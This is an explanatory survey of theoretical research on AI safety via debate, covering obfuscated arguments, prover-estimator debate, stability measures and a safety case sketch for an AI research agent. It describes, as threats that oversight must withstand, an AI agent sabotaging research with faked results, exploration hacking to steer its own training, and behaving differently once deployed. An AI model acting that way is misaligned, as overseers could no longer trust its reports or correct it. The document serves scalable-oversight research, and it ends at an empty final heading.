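# Open theoretical problems and research agendas in AI safety via debate

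## What debate theory proves and what it assumes

AI safety via debate is a proposal for training AI systems on questions whose answers are too hard for a person to check directly. Two systems argue about an answer, a human judge decides which argued better, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It addresses what researchers now call scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to a system whose work its supervisors cannot evaluate unaided. Much of the research on debate uses computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to work out when a weak judge can get correct answers from much stronger debaters.

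### The game

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and then a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so neither benefits from leaving a weak argument unchallenged. The debates are mainly for training, and afterward the system can answer questions directly.

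Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Alice now needs a further objection or she loses. The debaters follow one line of argument rather than listing everything relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. A debater who abandons that line, for example by switching to Hawaii, loses.

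The full argument for the right answer is a tree of every point and counterpoint, too large for anyone to read. A single path through the tree is still evidence about the whole, because a strong debater avoids branches where it would lose. Similarly, an amateur watching two Go professionals cannot evaluate their moves but can count the score at the end. All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They consider whether the claim holds in any particular setting an empirical question.

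Most later theory gives the players different jobs. Alice defends an answer, and Bob tries to show that it is wrong.

### The 2018 theorem

To prove results about the game, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program J that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They assume the debaters have unlimited computing power.

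Without debaters, the judge J can answer only the questions it can solve by itself, which form the class P. If Alice can give J evidence x to check, the class grows to NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify once found. If Bob can then reply, Alice wins on question q only if she has a statement x that J accepts whatever reply y Bob makes, written ∃x ∀y J(q, x, y) = 1. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the formula. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class grows to PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The theorem states that every PSPACE problem has a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play gives the right answer. It follows from the textbook fact that every such problem can be written as a formula that alternates "there exists" and "for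 all" in this way.

Counting primes is one of their examples. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims seven and splits her count into four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The lower count is right (2, 3, 5 and 7), so Bob challenges the upper one, where the only primes are 11 and 13. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second count. After two more rounds, Alice must defend the claim that a single number, perhaps 15, is prime. The judge has to add a few small numbers and test just one for primality. A range of 2ⁿ numbers needs only n rounds of halving.

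Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies only and do not expect trainable systems to achieve all of PSPACE. The theorem shows that a judge's limited computing power need not by itself put a low ceiling on what debate can supervise, but it assumes very capable debaters. Bob has to know which half of the range contains the false count. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that finding the flawed subproblem may take far more computation than creating it did.

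### A computation too expensive to run

People are not polynomial-time programs, so later work needs a model that includes human judgment. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) gives a convenient one, in which a procedure M splits a question into subclaims and keeps splitting those until each piece is simple enough to ask a person. M then combines the answers, level by level, to answer the original question. The splitting is called a decomposition, and the pieces at the bottom are called leaf questions.

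The model represents the people who answer the leaf questions as a human oracle, H: X → ΔY, which takes a question and returns an answer. Here X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. H is probabilistic because different people, or the same person on different days, may answer the same question differently. M(H) is the result of running M with these people answering the leaf questions.

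Irving assumes that running M in full would give a safe answer but take too many resources. Debate is then a way to get M's answer with a fraction of those resources. In a forum comment, Irving similarly splits the safety question into whether every slightly perturbed version of the full computation is safe and whether training by debate produces one of those versions. If people share a bias on the leaf questions, M(H) can be wrong regardless of what the debaters do.

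A small decomposition shows where the savings come from. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, use code review as a running example, and the following is a simplified variant. Alice claims that a change to a program is ready to merge, and rests this on three subclaims:

- the new function returns the right values;
- it uses an external library correctly;
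- it breaks nothing that other code relies on.

The claim holds only if all three subclaims hold. Each subclaim depends on three leaf questions. For the library subclaim, these might be whether the documentation describes the behaviour Alice relies on, whether production runs the version the documentation covers, and whether the code passes its arguments in the right order. M would put all nine leaf questions to a person. In a debate, Bob picks the library subclaim and then the question about the version, and the person checks only that question. If production runs an older version, Alice loses after a single query.

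With q subclaims at each split and d levels of splitting, M asks qᵈ leaf questions, which is 9 here and 59,049 at ten levels. One debate still asks only one, but this comparison favors debate because it assumes that Bob knows where to look. Suppose exactly one of the nine leaf answers is false and Bob can only guess which. He finds it one time in nine, so catching Alice with 95% probability would take 26 independent debates, whereas asking all nine questions would catch her for certain. For an all-or-nothing argument like this one, the entire reduction in questions comes from Bob's ability to locate the flaw.

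### Completeness and soundness

Theorists judge a debate protocol by two guarantees. Completeness means an honest debater can win when its answer is correct. Soundness means a wrong answer loses with at least a stated probability. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines these guarantees for yes-or-no questions using two probabilities, c above one half and s below it. If the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice who argues for yes must win with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. If the correct answer is no, an honest Bob must keep Alice's chance of winning to at most s, whatever Alice does.

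Their definition limits the honest player's computing time and gives the dishonest player unlimited computing power, which formalizes the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying. When human answers are random, their protocol achieves c = 3/5 and s = 2/5. Repeating the debate improves these numbers quickly. A player who wins each debate with probability 3/5 wins the majority of 101 independent debates about 98% of the time.

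Li and colleagues prove soundness for each individual question, so an honest Bob has a known minimum chance of exposing any wrong answer, and repeating the debate can raise that chance. For prover-estimator debate, where Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove soundness only on average over a distribution of questions. A system could meet this average guarantee and still be consistently wrong on some small set of questions.

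The theorems for both versions define correctness by the human oracle's answers at the leaves, so neither guarantees a verdict that is true in the ordinary sense. If the oracle is wrong about which library version production runs, a protocol with perfect completeness and soundness will still reach the wrong verdict on the merge.

### The chain of conditions

Getting from a theorem of this kind to a trained system that people can rely on takes five conditions.

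The debaters must be able to play the honest strategy with the computing power they have. In practice, Bob may face an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument that is easy to produce but whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find.

The arguments must also tolerate small errors, because trained debaters only approximate M and human answers are imprecise. Theorists call this property stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because it rejects Alice's case, even a correct one, when she has only unstable arguments.

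Debate theory also assumes that the judge is reliable enough at the leaves. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) expect random errors to average out over training. They worry instead about systematic errors, which recur on the same questions no matter how often the judge is asked.

The claims also need a fixed meaning. Suppose Alice supports one subclaim by calling a program "reliable" because it passed its tests, and supports another by arguing that a reliable program needs no monitoring. A person who sees only one of these leaf questions will find nothing wrong with it. Buhl and colleagues point out that M itself could miss the change in meaning if it consults people only at the leaves, so running the entire computation would not help.

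Finally, training has to reach the play that the theorem describes. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier theory mostly analysed the game for a known judge and ignored debate's role as a training protocol. They treat debate as an online learning problem, in which a learner improves as cases arrive one after another, and find situations where adversarial debate is not the best way to learn from a judge. They also show that a few errors in judgment can cause a large error in learning. This gives some reason to doubt that random errors average out, though how much depends on whether randomly placed errors are among the damaging ones. A capable model could also interfere with its own training through exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain actions so that training never reinforces them.

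### Four claims for a safety case

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, have made the most explicit attempt to combine these conditions into one argument. Their paper sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Here, the system is an agent that an AI company uses for its own AI research. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre. The paper considers only sabotage, such as faked results, in detail.

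In a forum version of the paper, UK AISI summarizes the argument in two steps. First, debate, exploration guarantees (evidence that the model is not missing high reward by leaving strategies untried), a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input together solve outer alignment, the problem of rewarding what the developers really want. Second, continued training during deployment solves inner alignment, the problem of getting the system to pursue that goal in new situations, at least where stakes are low. This summary omits stability and settled meaning, which are both part of the full argument. The table lists the full argument's four main claims, where ε′ and ε are error rates and ε is slightly larger.

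| Claim | Conditions it depends on | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater can gain much by changing its policy | Debaters able to play the honest strategy; training that reaches the intended play | A proof that efficient debaters exist; diminishing returns from further training; exploration guarantees |
| In any such equilibrium the system is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases | No winning obfuscated arguments; stability; a reliable judge; settled meaning | A proof that the protocol approximates M; trial debates on questions with known answers |
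| During deployment the error rate does not drift above ε | Training that continues to reach the intended play | A correctly configured programme of online training |
| An error rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable outcomes | The error rate from the other three claims, plus a low-stakes setting | Threat modelling; a calculation of how many bad actions to expect |

The argument depends most on the claim about correctness in equilibrium. Nobody can check the system's hardest answers directly against the truth, so Buhl and colleagues use M to argue for this claim. They need the system's outputs to match those of a slightly perturbed M, and such outputs to be true for most tasks. Obfuscated arguments could prevent the match, and instability, unreliable judges or shifting definitions could make M's outputs false. Buhl and colleagues list no evidence for stability.

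The claim about reaching equilibrium is no better supported, since they do not know how to obtain robust exploration guarantees. Such guarantees would not help much on their own, because if the judge rewards wrong answers, a model that explores more thoroughly may only get better at giving them. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

The remaining two claims concern deployment. A model might play well in training and differently afterwards, so the sketch also subjects every answer and action to debate during deployment and regularly retrains the model on the results. The final claim is then mostly arithmetic. With invented numbers, an agent that takes 10,000 actions in one run at an error rate of 0.1% should take about ten bad actions. If convincing sabotage requires fifty, the run is probably safe even if every error is as harmful as an adversary could make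 it, as Buhl and colleagues pessimistically assume. This reasoning requires that separate runs cannot coordinate. It also fails wherever one or two bad actions can do serious harm, because retraining would correct the system only after the damage was done.

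## Debaters with limited computing power

The 2018 theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob always knows which of Alice's subclaims is false. Real debaters have limited computing power, and Alice may be able to easily plant a flaw that Bob could find only through a search that grows exponentially with the length of the question. Bob can then only guess where the flaw is, and if only one leaf answer is false, debate no longer saves any human effort.

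Barnes and Christiano write in *Debate update* (2020) that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the problems that debate can reliably settle shrink from PSPACE to MA. MA is the class of problems for which a fast checker that may use random numbers can verify a fully written-out proof. The original hope was that debate could reach arguments far too long to write out.

### How the problem came to light

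Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in experiments where people debated physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. Dishonest debaters first exploited ordinary weaknesses in the rules, which the researchers fixed one by one. To stop evasion, they made debaters state explicit claims and continued the debate on one disputed claim. To stop debaters from changing what their words meant, they used cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a statement. The copy does not know how the debate continued, so it cannot tailor its answers. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

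They found no fix for obfuscated arguments. Their method for building one is clearest in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement S that neither debater can settle and that is about 50% likely to be true. She then asserts that S is true and that S implies F. One of these assertions must be false, but Bob cannot tell which because he cannot settle S.

Alice can repeat the trick on both assertions. To defend S, she picks another unsettled statement T and asserts "T implies S" and "if T implies S, then S". To defend "S implies F", she picks a statement U and does the same. She has now made four assertions, exactly one of which is false.

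| Facts that neither debater knows | The only false assertion |
|---|---|
| S false, T true | T implies S |
| S false, T false | If T implies S, then S |
| S true, U true | U implies that S implies F |
| S true, U false | If U implies that S implies F, then S implies F |

Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 assertions, and checking one at random finds the false one less than 0.1% of the time. Alice does not know which one is false either, so questioning her would not help.

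Factoring gives a more natural example. Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large secret primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime. Alice divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims, for each interval, that it contains no factor. To say which claim is false, Bob would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can do that efficiently.

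Barnes and Christiano do not think the factoring trick would work in a real debate, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is hard and that his failure to find a factor proves little. They worried more about their physics examples. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying, and the judge could not distinguish it from an honest one. An expert might sense that an argument takes an oddly messy route, but this sense comes from solving many similar problems and is hard to justify to a layperson. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of them had reached about 30 statements each when less than half written, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf answer to side with the honest debater.

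This evidence shows that people can construct such arguments, but not how often trained AI debaters would. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws. Irving has since said that later experiments on scalable oversight lacked the statistical power to detect the problem.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checking would expose a flaw if it had one. Arguments meet this condition if they are short enough to check thoroughly, or so robust that they fail only when many of their parts are wrong. Later protocols have made progress on both kinds of argument.

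### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, is for arguments that Alice can write out in full. Suppose the computation M has T steps, some of which call for a human judgment. In the simplest version, Alice writes down all T steps and predicts what a person would say at each step that needs a judgment. Bob points to a step he considers wrong. The judge checks only that step, asking a person at most one question.

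Alice cannot hide a flaw here because each step depends on only a small part of the transcript. Bob can redo the steps in order and stop at the first error, which takes him about as long as running M honestly. Extra computing power does not help a dishonest Alice, because Bob can find a false step this way however long she spent choosing it.

The table shows how the required resources grow, ignoring constant factors. l is the length of a question to a person, and K measures how strongly the result depends on the probabilities of human answers. Both columns assume that the judge can use cross-examination.

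| Cost | Human answers fixed | Human answers random |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's computing time | T log T | K²T log T |
| Judge's computing time | l log T | K² + l log T |
| Questions put to people | A constant number | K² |

Only the judge's questions take human time, because the two debaters, Alice and Bob, predict human answers themselves. After training, they still debate each answer, but no person takes part, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

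When human answers are random, Alice has to predict probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes one study and estimates that three quarters of people would agree that it has a clear methodological flaw. The protocol then needs a random answer that is "yes" with probability 3/4. Neither debater should control this answer, so each supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two numbers and keeps the fractional part. If Bob disputes the 3/4, he stops the debate, and the judge asks many people about that study and compares their answers with Alice's estimate.

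The judge can detect only errors above a certain size, so small errors must not add up to a wrong result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require M to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability that M outputs "yes" changes by less than Kδ.

Suppose M asks 1,000 questions and outputs "yes" only if every answer is yes. If people are certain to say yes each time, M always outputs "yes". If each probability falls to 99.9%, M outputs "yes" only about 37% of the time. A change of 0.001 in each probability has changed the probability of a "yes" output by 0.63, so K is over 630 and K² is about 400,000, far more than the 1,000 questions M asks. If M instead takes a majority vote, and people independently say yes to each question with probability 90%, the result flips only if that probability falls by about 40 percentage points, and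 K is below 3. In general, the protocol saves human effort only when K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

Even then, the constants are enormous. With K = 1, the judge must collect roughly 20 million answers about the one disputed step, according to the proof's formula. The theorem shows how the judge's workload scales but doesn't give a realistic estimate of its size.

A more basic limitation, which Brown-Cohen and Irving discuss in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), is that Alice must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. A model may learn shortcuts that answer a question quickly, but an argument for the same answer that people could follow might be as long as the model's entire training dataset.

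The obvious remedy is for Alice to write a short argument in her own terms and expand only the step that Bob challenges. If the short argument has 10,000 steps and each expands into another 10,000, she writes 20,000 steps instead of 100 million. But this brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments, because Alice can fill her short argument with steps that neither debater can settle, and Bob then doesn't know which one to challenge.

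Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting Bob show that Alice is bluffing. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes himself and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product's factors. If the copy cannot answer, Alice probably cannot support her claims about the original number either. This requires Bob to create problems that look just like Alice's but have a known solution. He can do this for factoring, but it is infeasible for some problems based on cryptographic hash functions. Failure on Bob's problem also counts against Alice only if that problem is about as hard as the original, and according to a reply under the post, nobody knew how to formalize this requirement usefully.

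Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that both debaters can predict human judgments very accurately on any question, and they leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate relies on robust arguments instead and does not require Alice to write everything out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published it in June 2025 and revised it in July 2026, after three new co-authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. In earlier recursive debates Bob chose which subclaim to challenge, whereas here Alice chooses:

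1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small starting reward if a random answer drawn with Bob's probability matches hers.
2. Alice states whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to every combination of true and false subclaims.
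4. The protocol draws one combination using Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the current claim. Alice gains the difference between this result and Bob's earlier probability if it lies in the direction she predicted, and otherwise loses it to Bob.
5. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim.
6. At the bottom, a person's answer replaces the random draw, and the debaters settle the final bet.

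The rewards grow each round by a factor ρ, which also sets how sensitive Alice's arguments may be to small errors.

The factoring example shows why Bob does not have to locate the flaw. Suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor. Exactly one interval does contain a factor, but nobody knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0. He gives each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true and specifies that exactly one is false. Every draw from these probabilities then implies that the number is not prime, which agrees with his estimate for the main claim, so Alice wins nothing in step 4.

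Now Alice has to pick an interval and bet that Bob's 90% is wrong. If she bets that it is too low and a person can settle the matter immediately, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. On average she breaks even, and betting the other way does no better. She has also missed the starting reward, which she would have earned by admitting that the number is not prime.

The general proof extends this idea to any strategy Alice might use. Bob's probabilities must be indistinguishable from the truth to Alice, which means she cannot predict the direction of his errors much better than chance, on average over the questions she meets. To show that such probabilities exist, the proof starts with Bob treating every combination of answers as equally likely. If some test based on Alice's abilities can exploit his estimates, he corrects them to defeat that test, and the process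 repeats until no such test remains. A standard result about online gradient descent, a method of learning by small corrections, limits how many corrections he needs. The resulting Bob is a circuit of limited size that uses Alice's abilities as it runs.

The theorem establishes that a good Bob exists but gives no practical way to build him, because each correction compares his estimates with the truth, which takes exponential time to find. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, includes proving that exponential time is unavoidable or finding a counterexample, and identifying natural assumptions under which a faster construction works.

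Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. His circuit has size O(q2³ᑫnd²/η²), where q is the number of subclaims at each level, n is the length of the question, d is the number of levels and η is the extra reward that the proof allows a dishonest Alice. The factor 2³ᑫ is 512 with three subclaims at each level, but about a billion with ten. The two debaters therefore need comparable effort only when each claim is split into only a few subclaims. AISI asks whether researchers can remove any of these factors.

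Bob's caution causes a problem when Alice is honest. Suppose her true claim rests on ten subclaims that must all hold. Bob can falsely reject the claim while being only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, and he can spread each of those errors over ten smaller subclaims at the next level. If the rewards grow fourfold per level while his errors shrink tenfold, lying becomes worthwhile for him after a few levels. This is why the protocol rejects correct arguments that small errors could overturn. It protects the judge from obfuscated arguments of this kind, but it doesn't solve the problem Barnes and Christiano originally posed, which was to distinguish such arguments from honest ones.

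The protocol also drops the exchange of argument and counterargument. Bob supplies only numbers, so he cannot explain to the judge why a claim looks suspicious. AISI lists as another open problem how to restore counterarguments and cross-examination without making obfuscation possible again.

### What Alice has to know

An honest Alice can win only if she recognizes where Bob is wrong. AISI asks whether the proof of the 2025 version of the theorem could work with a prover who estimates probabilities less accurately. In the revised proof, Alice knows the correct answer to each subclaim, compares it with Bob's probability and pursues the largest error. The theorem lets her fail on a small fraction of questions, but on all the others she must be right about every subclaim that could come up.

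This requirement is difficult to relax because the final bets are much larger than the reward for honesty. With ρ = 2 and five levels, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/64, but she can lose as much as 1 on a single mistaken bet in the last round. If Bob could steer her toward subclaims on which she was wrong, occasional mistakes would eliminate her advantage. A relaxed theorem would have to assume a limit on either how often Alice errs or how well Bob can predict her errors.

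Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a decomposition A-provable when Alice can answer all its subclaims. Irving explains in a forum comment why they cannot drop this condition. Mathematicians can rewrite a problem as a polynomial and evaluate it at a huge number of points, which gives plenty of independent evidence about the answer. Almost any argument could be made to look robust this way. But Alice may have no feasible way to compute those values, and then she could not use the argument because she could not answer its subclaims.

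The condition excludes some answers that a model can reliably get right. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often justifiably be 90% confident in an answer even when they can't write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Their confidence may come from experience with many similar cases. An AI system could likewise have learned reliable patterns from data and still be unable to tell whether the subclaims are true in any argument that people can follow. Prover-estimator debate doesn't guarantee that the system can win with an answer based on those patterns, even if the answer is right.

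AISI suggests that a weaker goal, honesty rather than correctness, might help here. Current theorems are about correctness and guarantee nothing about problems that debate cannot solve correctly. A theorem about honesty might instead ensure that the system gives its best guess. AISI tentatively defines this to mean that no small circuit built from the model's own abilities can distinguish correct runs of the computation from incorrect ones much better than chance. It is an open question whether this weaker goal would reduce the demands on Alice or the computing power that Bob needs.

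### When one debater is stronger

The proof also assumes that Bob can do whatever Alice can. It represents the debaters' abilities as a shared set of functions, and Bob's circuit can call the same functions Alice uses. Bob needs this access because he has to anticipate every pattern she could notice in his errors.

Suppose instead that Alice created the number in the factoring example by multiplying two secret primes. She knows which interval contains a factor, so she can pick any of the other nine, bet that Bob's 90% is too low and gain 0.1 every time. The proof's limit on her winnings no longer holds. A more capable Alice could get the same advantage without a secret by using a factoring method that Bob does not have.

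When commenters on a forum asked why Alice could not hide a flaw from Bob, Irving replied that the theory is about debaters with the same heuristics (learned shortcuts and rules of thumb). In practice, they would be the same language model or two similar ones. He acknowledged that the paper had not stated this assumption explicitly, because the researchers had taken it for granted for years. Irving thinks Alice should not be able to hide things from Bob if he can also see her thoughts or her context (the material she is working from). He agreed that this fails when Alice is a stronger or very different model, because she could then use arguments that Bob cannot defend against. He wrote that any result of this kind needs some version of the rule that "B knows what A knows".

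Using one model for both roles gives the debaters the same general abilities, but not necessarily the same information. If Alice has spent hours on a research project and Bob sees only the finished paper, she may know about a discarded experiment that he has no reason to suspect. Irving's condition would require Bob to see her intermediate work too. That helps only if this work reveals what she knows, which the theorem assumes without proving.

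One suggestion in the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* is to give Bob more computing power and check whether the verdict changes. This may help in milder cases, such as finding the best option, where further effort gradually turns up better answers. It would not help with factoring, because a somewhat longer search usually finds nothing.

Li and colleagues' 2026 protocol for the same class of robust arguments does not require matched debaters. Bob picks subclaims at random, with weights he calculates from Alice's claimed answers and how the subclaims combine. The guarantee against wrong answers holds however capable Alice is, but an honest Alice must still be able to answer her own subclaims correctly.

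## Arguments that small errors can overturn

Even when a conclusion is true, prover-estimator debate and Li and colleagues' protocol reject arguments for it that a few small errors could overturn. The range of tasks debate can supervise therefore depends on how common these fragile arguments are and whether an honest debater can replace them with stable ones.

### Measuring stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. Suppose the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, even when an adversary chooses which errors occur together. For the earlier claim that rests on ten subclaims, ρ is 10, because an adversary with an error rate of only 10% on each subclaim can make exactly one wrong every time, which makes the conclusion wrong every time.

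The mistake the three new co-authors found in the 2025 paper was in this definition. The original limited the error in each subclaim's probability given the answers to earlier subclaims, whereas the corrected version limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability. AISI's list of open problems includes the question of whether the original definition was the right one, and the correction settles at least part of it.

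The corrected ρ turns out to equal fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from query complexity, which studies how many inputs an algorithm must look at to determine a result. To calculate it, list every set of subclaims whose answers would reverse the conclusion if they were all reversed together. Each such set is a sensitive block. Give each block B a weight w_B of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1. ρ is the largest total weight that this rule allows:

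ρ = max Σ w_B, where Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks containing subclaim i, for every i.

A high ρ means there are many ways to reverse the conclusion, with little overlap between them. An adversary can switch between them to keep the error rate on each subclaim low.

The same number is the solution to a second problem, called the dual. This time each subclaim i gets a weight t_i of zero or more, every sensitive block must have a total weight of at least 1, and the aim is to make the overall total as small as possible:

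ρ = min Σ t_i, where Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the subclaims in block B, for every B.

The maximum describes the best way to hide errors, and the minimum describes the best way to look for them.

Li and colleagues use the example of an AI agent doing social science research. Alice claims that a statistical assumption is reasonable because most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose she says that 66 of 99 papers do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can give each of the 66 papers a weight of 1/17 and ignore the others. Every sensitive block then has a weight of at least 1, and the weights total 66/17, or about 4. If he checks one of the 66 at random, his chance of picking a paper that Alice is wrong about is at least 17/66, or about 26%.

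If Alice says only 50 papers support the assumption, one mistake would reverse the majority. Then ρ is 50, and a random check may have only a 2% chance of finding the mistake. The table compares these cases with conjunctions, which hold only if all their subclaims hold.

| Alice's argument | Fewest wrong answers that reverse it | ρ | Guaranteed chance that one check finds an error |
|---|---|---|---|
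| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 17 | About 4 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All n subclaims hold, so the claim holds | 1 | n | 1/n |
| One named subclaim fails, so the conjunction fails | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The last two rows show that a conjunction is much harder to defend than its rejection. Bob knows exactly what to check if Alice says that a code change is not ready because of one particular bug, but not if she says that it is ready because it has no bugs.

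### A protocol that limits ρ

Before the debate, the participants agree on a rule for combining answers (such as a majority vote), a limit on ρ and a number of levels d. Li and colleagues' protocol then works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits it into q subclaims and answers each of them. If the agreed rule does not turn these answers into her answer to the original question, she loses.
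3. Bob calculates ρ for her split. If it is above the limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, choosing subclaim i with probability t_i divided by the sum of all the weights.
5. Alice now has to defend her answer to that subclaim in the same way, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the debate has gone down d levels.
6. A person answers the leaf question they have reached. Alice wins if her answer matches.

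Bob's calculation is easy for a majority vote, but it may be impractical for a complicated rule with many subclaims, because the number of possible blocks can grow as 2^q.

An honest Alice always wins if she can split the question within the limit on ρ and answer every subclaim correctly. If her original answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least ρ^-d, whatever she does.

The proof follows the error down the tree. If Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong but her split passes both checks, then correcting her wrong answers to the subclaims would reverse the conclusion, so those subclaims form a sensitive block. Bob's weights on that block add up to at least 1, and all his weights add up to at most ρ, so he picks a subclaim she got wrong with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies at each of the d levels, and at the bottom a person contradicts her wrong answer.

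For example, suppose ρ is 4, each claim has 99 subclaims and the debate has three levels. One debate catches a wrong answer with probability at least 1/64. Since an honest Alice never loses, a single loss is enough to reject her answer, and 191 debates catch a wrong answer with 95% probability. Alice answers at most 191 × 3 × 99 = 56,727 subclaims in these debates, which is much less work than writing out the full tree, with its 99³ = 970,299 leaf questions.

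This calculation assumes that people always give the same correct answer to a leaf question. If they answered wrongly at random 1% of the time, an honest Alice would have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of the 191 debates. The judge would have to compare how often she loses with how often people make mistakes, which would take more debates.

The guarantee also depends on the agreed rule. Correct answers to the subclaims must always produce the correct answer to the main claim, so in the example everyone must already accept that a majority of papers settles the matter. Li and colleagues require that people can easily verify this, and they allow the rule to exclude splits that may be valid but are hard to check. In a real dispute, some of the hardest judgments could be about what the evidence would prove, and the protocol works only if people make those judgments reliably at every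 split.

### What the lower bound rules out

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better on the same tree of subclaims if it can learn about human judgment only by asking questions. They treat an honest Bob and the judge as a single checker who can see the whole tree and talk to Alice without limit. If every split has at least a given ρ, the checker needs on the order of ρ^d questions. For ρ = 4 and three levels, the checker needs at least 58 questions to be right 95% of the time, compared with 191 in the illustration above.

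The proof uses the adversary's side of the calculation. There are so many sensitive blocks, with so little overlap, that a checker who asks m questions has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about some particular block. If people would have given the opposite answer to every question in that block, the correct conclusion would be different, but the checker would usually see the same answers. The theorem requires all leaf questions to be distinct, since otherwise one answer could settle many leaves.

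Doubly-efficient debate can work with a single human answer. This is consistent with the bound, which counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, because Bob has to check the entire argument. The bound therefore sets a minimum on the total checking a protocol requires, but some of that checking need not take human time.

Li and colleagues suggest two ways around it. One is to use the limits on Alice's computing power. In the proof, she can use any strategy, but a real Alice may be unable to keep up a convincing lie, and Bob might be able to exploit this because he can solve the same problems she can. Li and colleagues do not propose a protocol for this.

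The other approach is to know more about human judgment than people's answers to individual questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives an example of how much this could help. It studies protocols with one AI system and no opponent, in which a computation consults an outside source such as a person or a database. If the source is a low-degree polynomial (a formula whose values at different points tightly constrain one another), the verifier needs to consult it only once. A standard conversion puts any database into this form. Human answers have no known structure of this kind. Li and colleagues think it is implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment, but they consider some weaker assumption possible.

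For sources without such structure, Chen and colleagues also need a form of stability. Their protocol works if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the source's answers are wrong, so that the verifier can check only a few. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-system protocol can work for every computation that consults an outside source, because a result may depend on every answer being right. Two quite different approaches therefore need stability, so the requirement is unlikely to be specific to one protocol's design.

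Li and colleagues' condition is somewhat more flexible. In the example with 99 papers, Bob would find an error at least 17% of the time if he spot-checked all of them equally, compared with 26% if he checked only the papers that Alice says support her.

### Making a fragile argument stable

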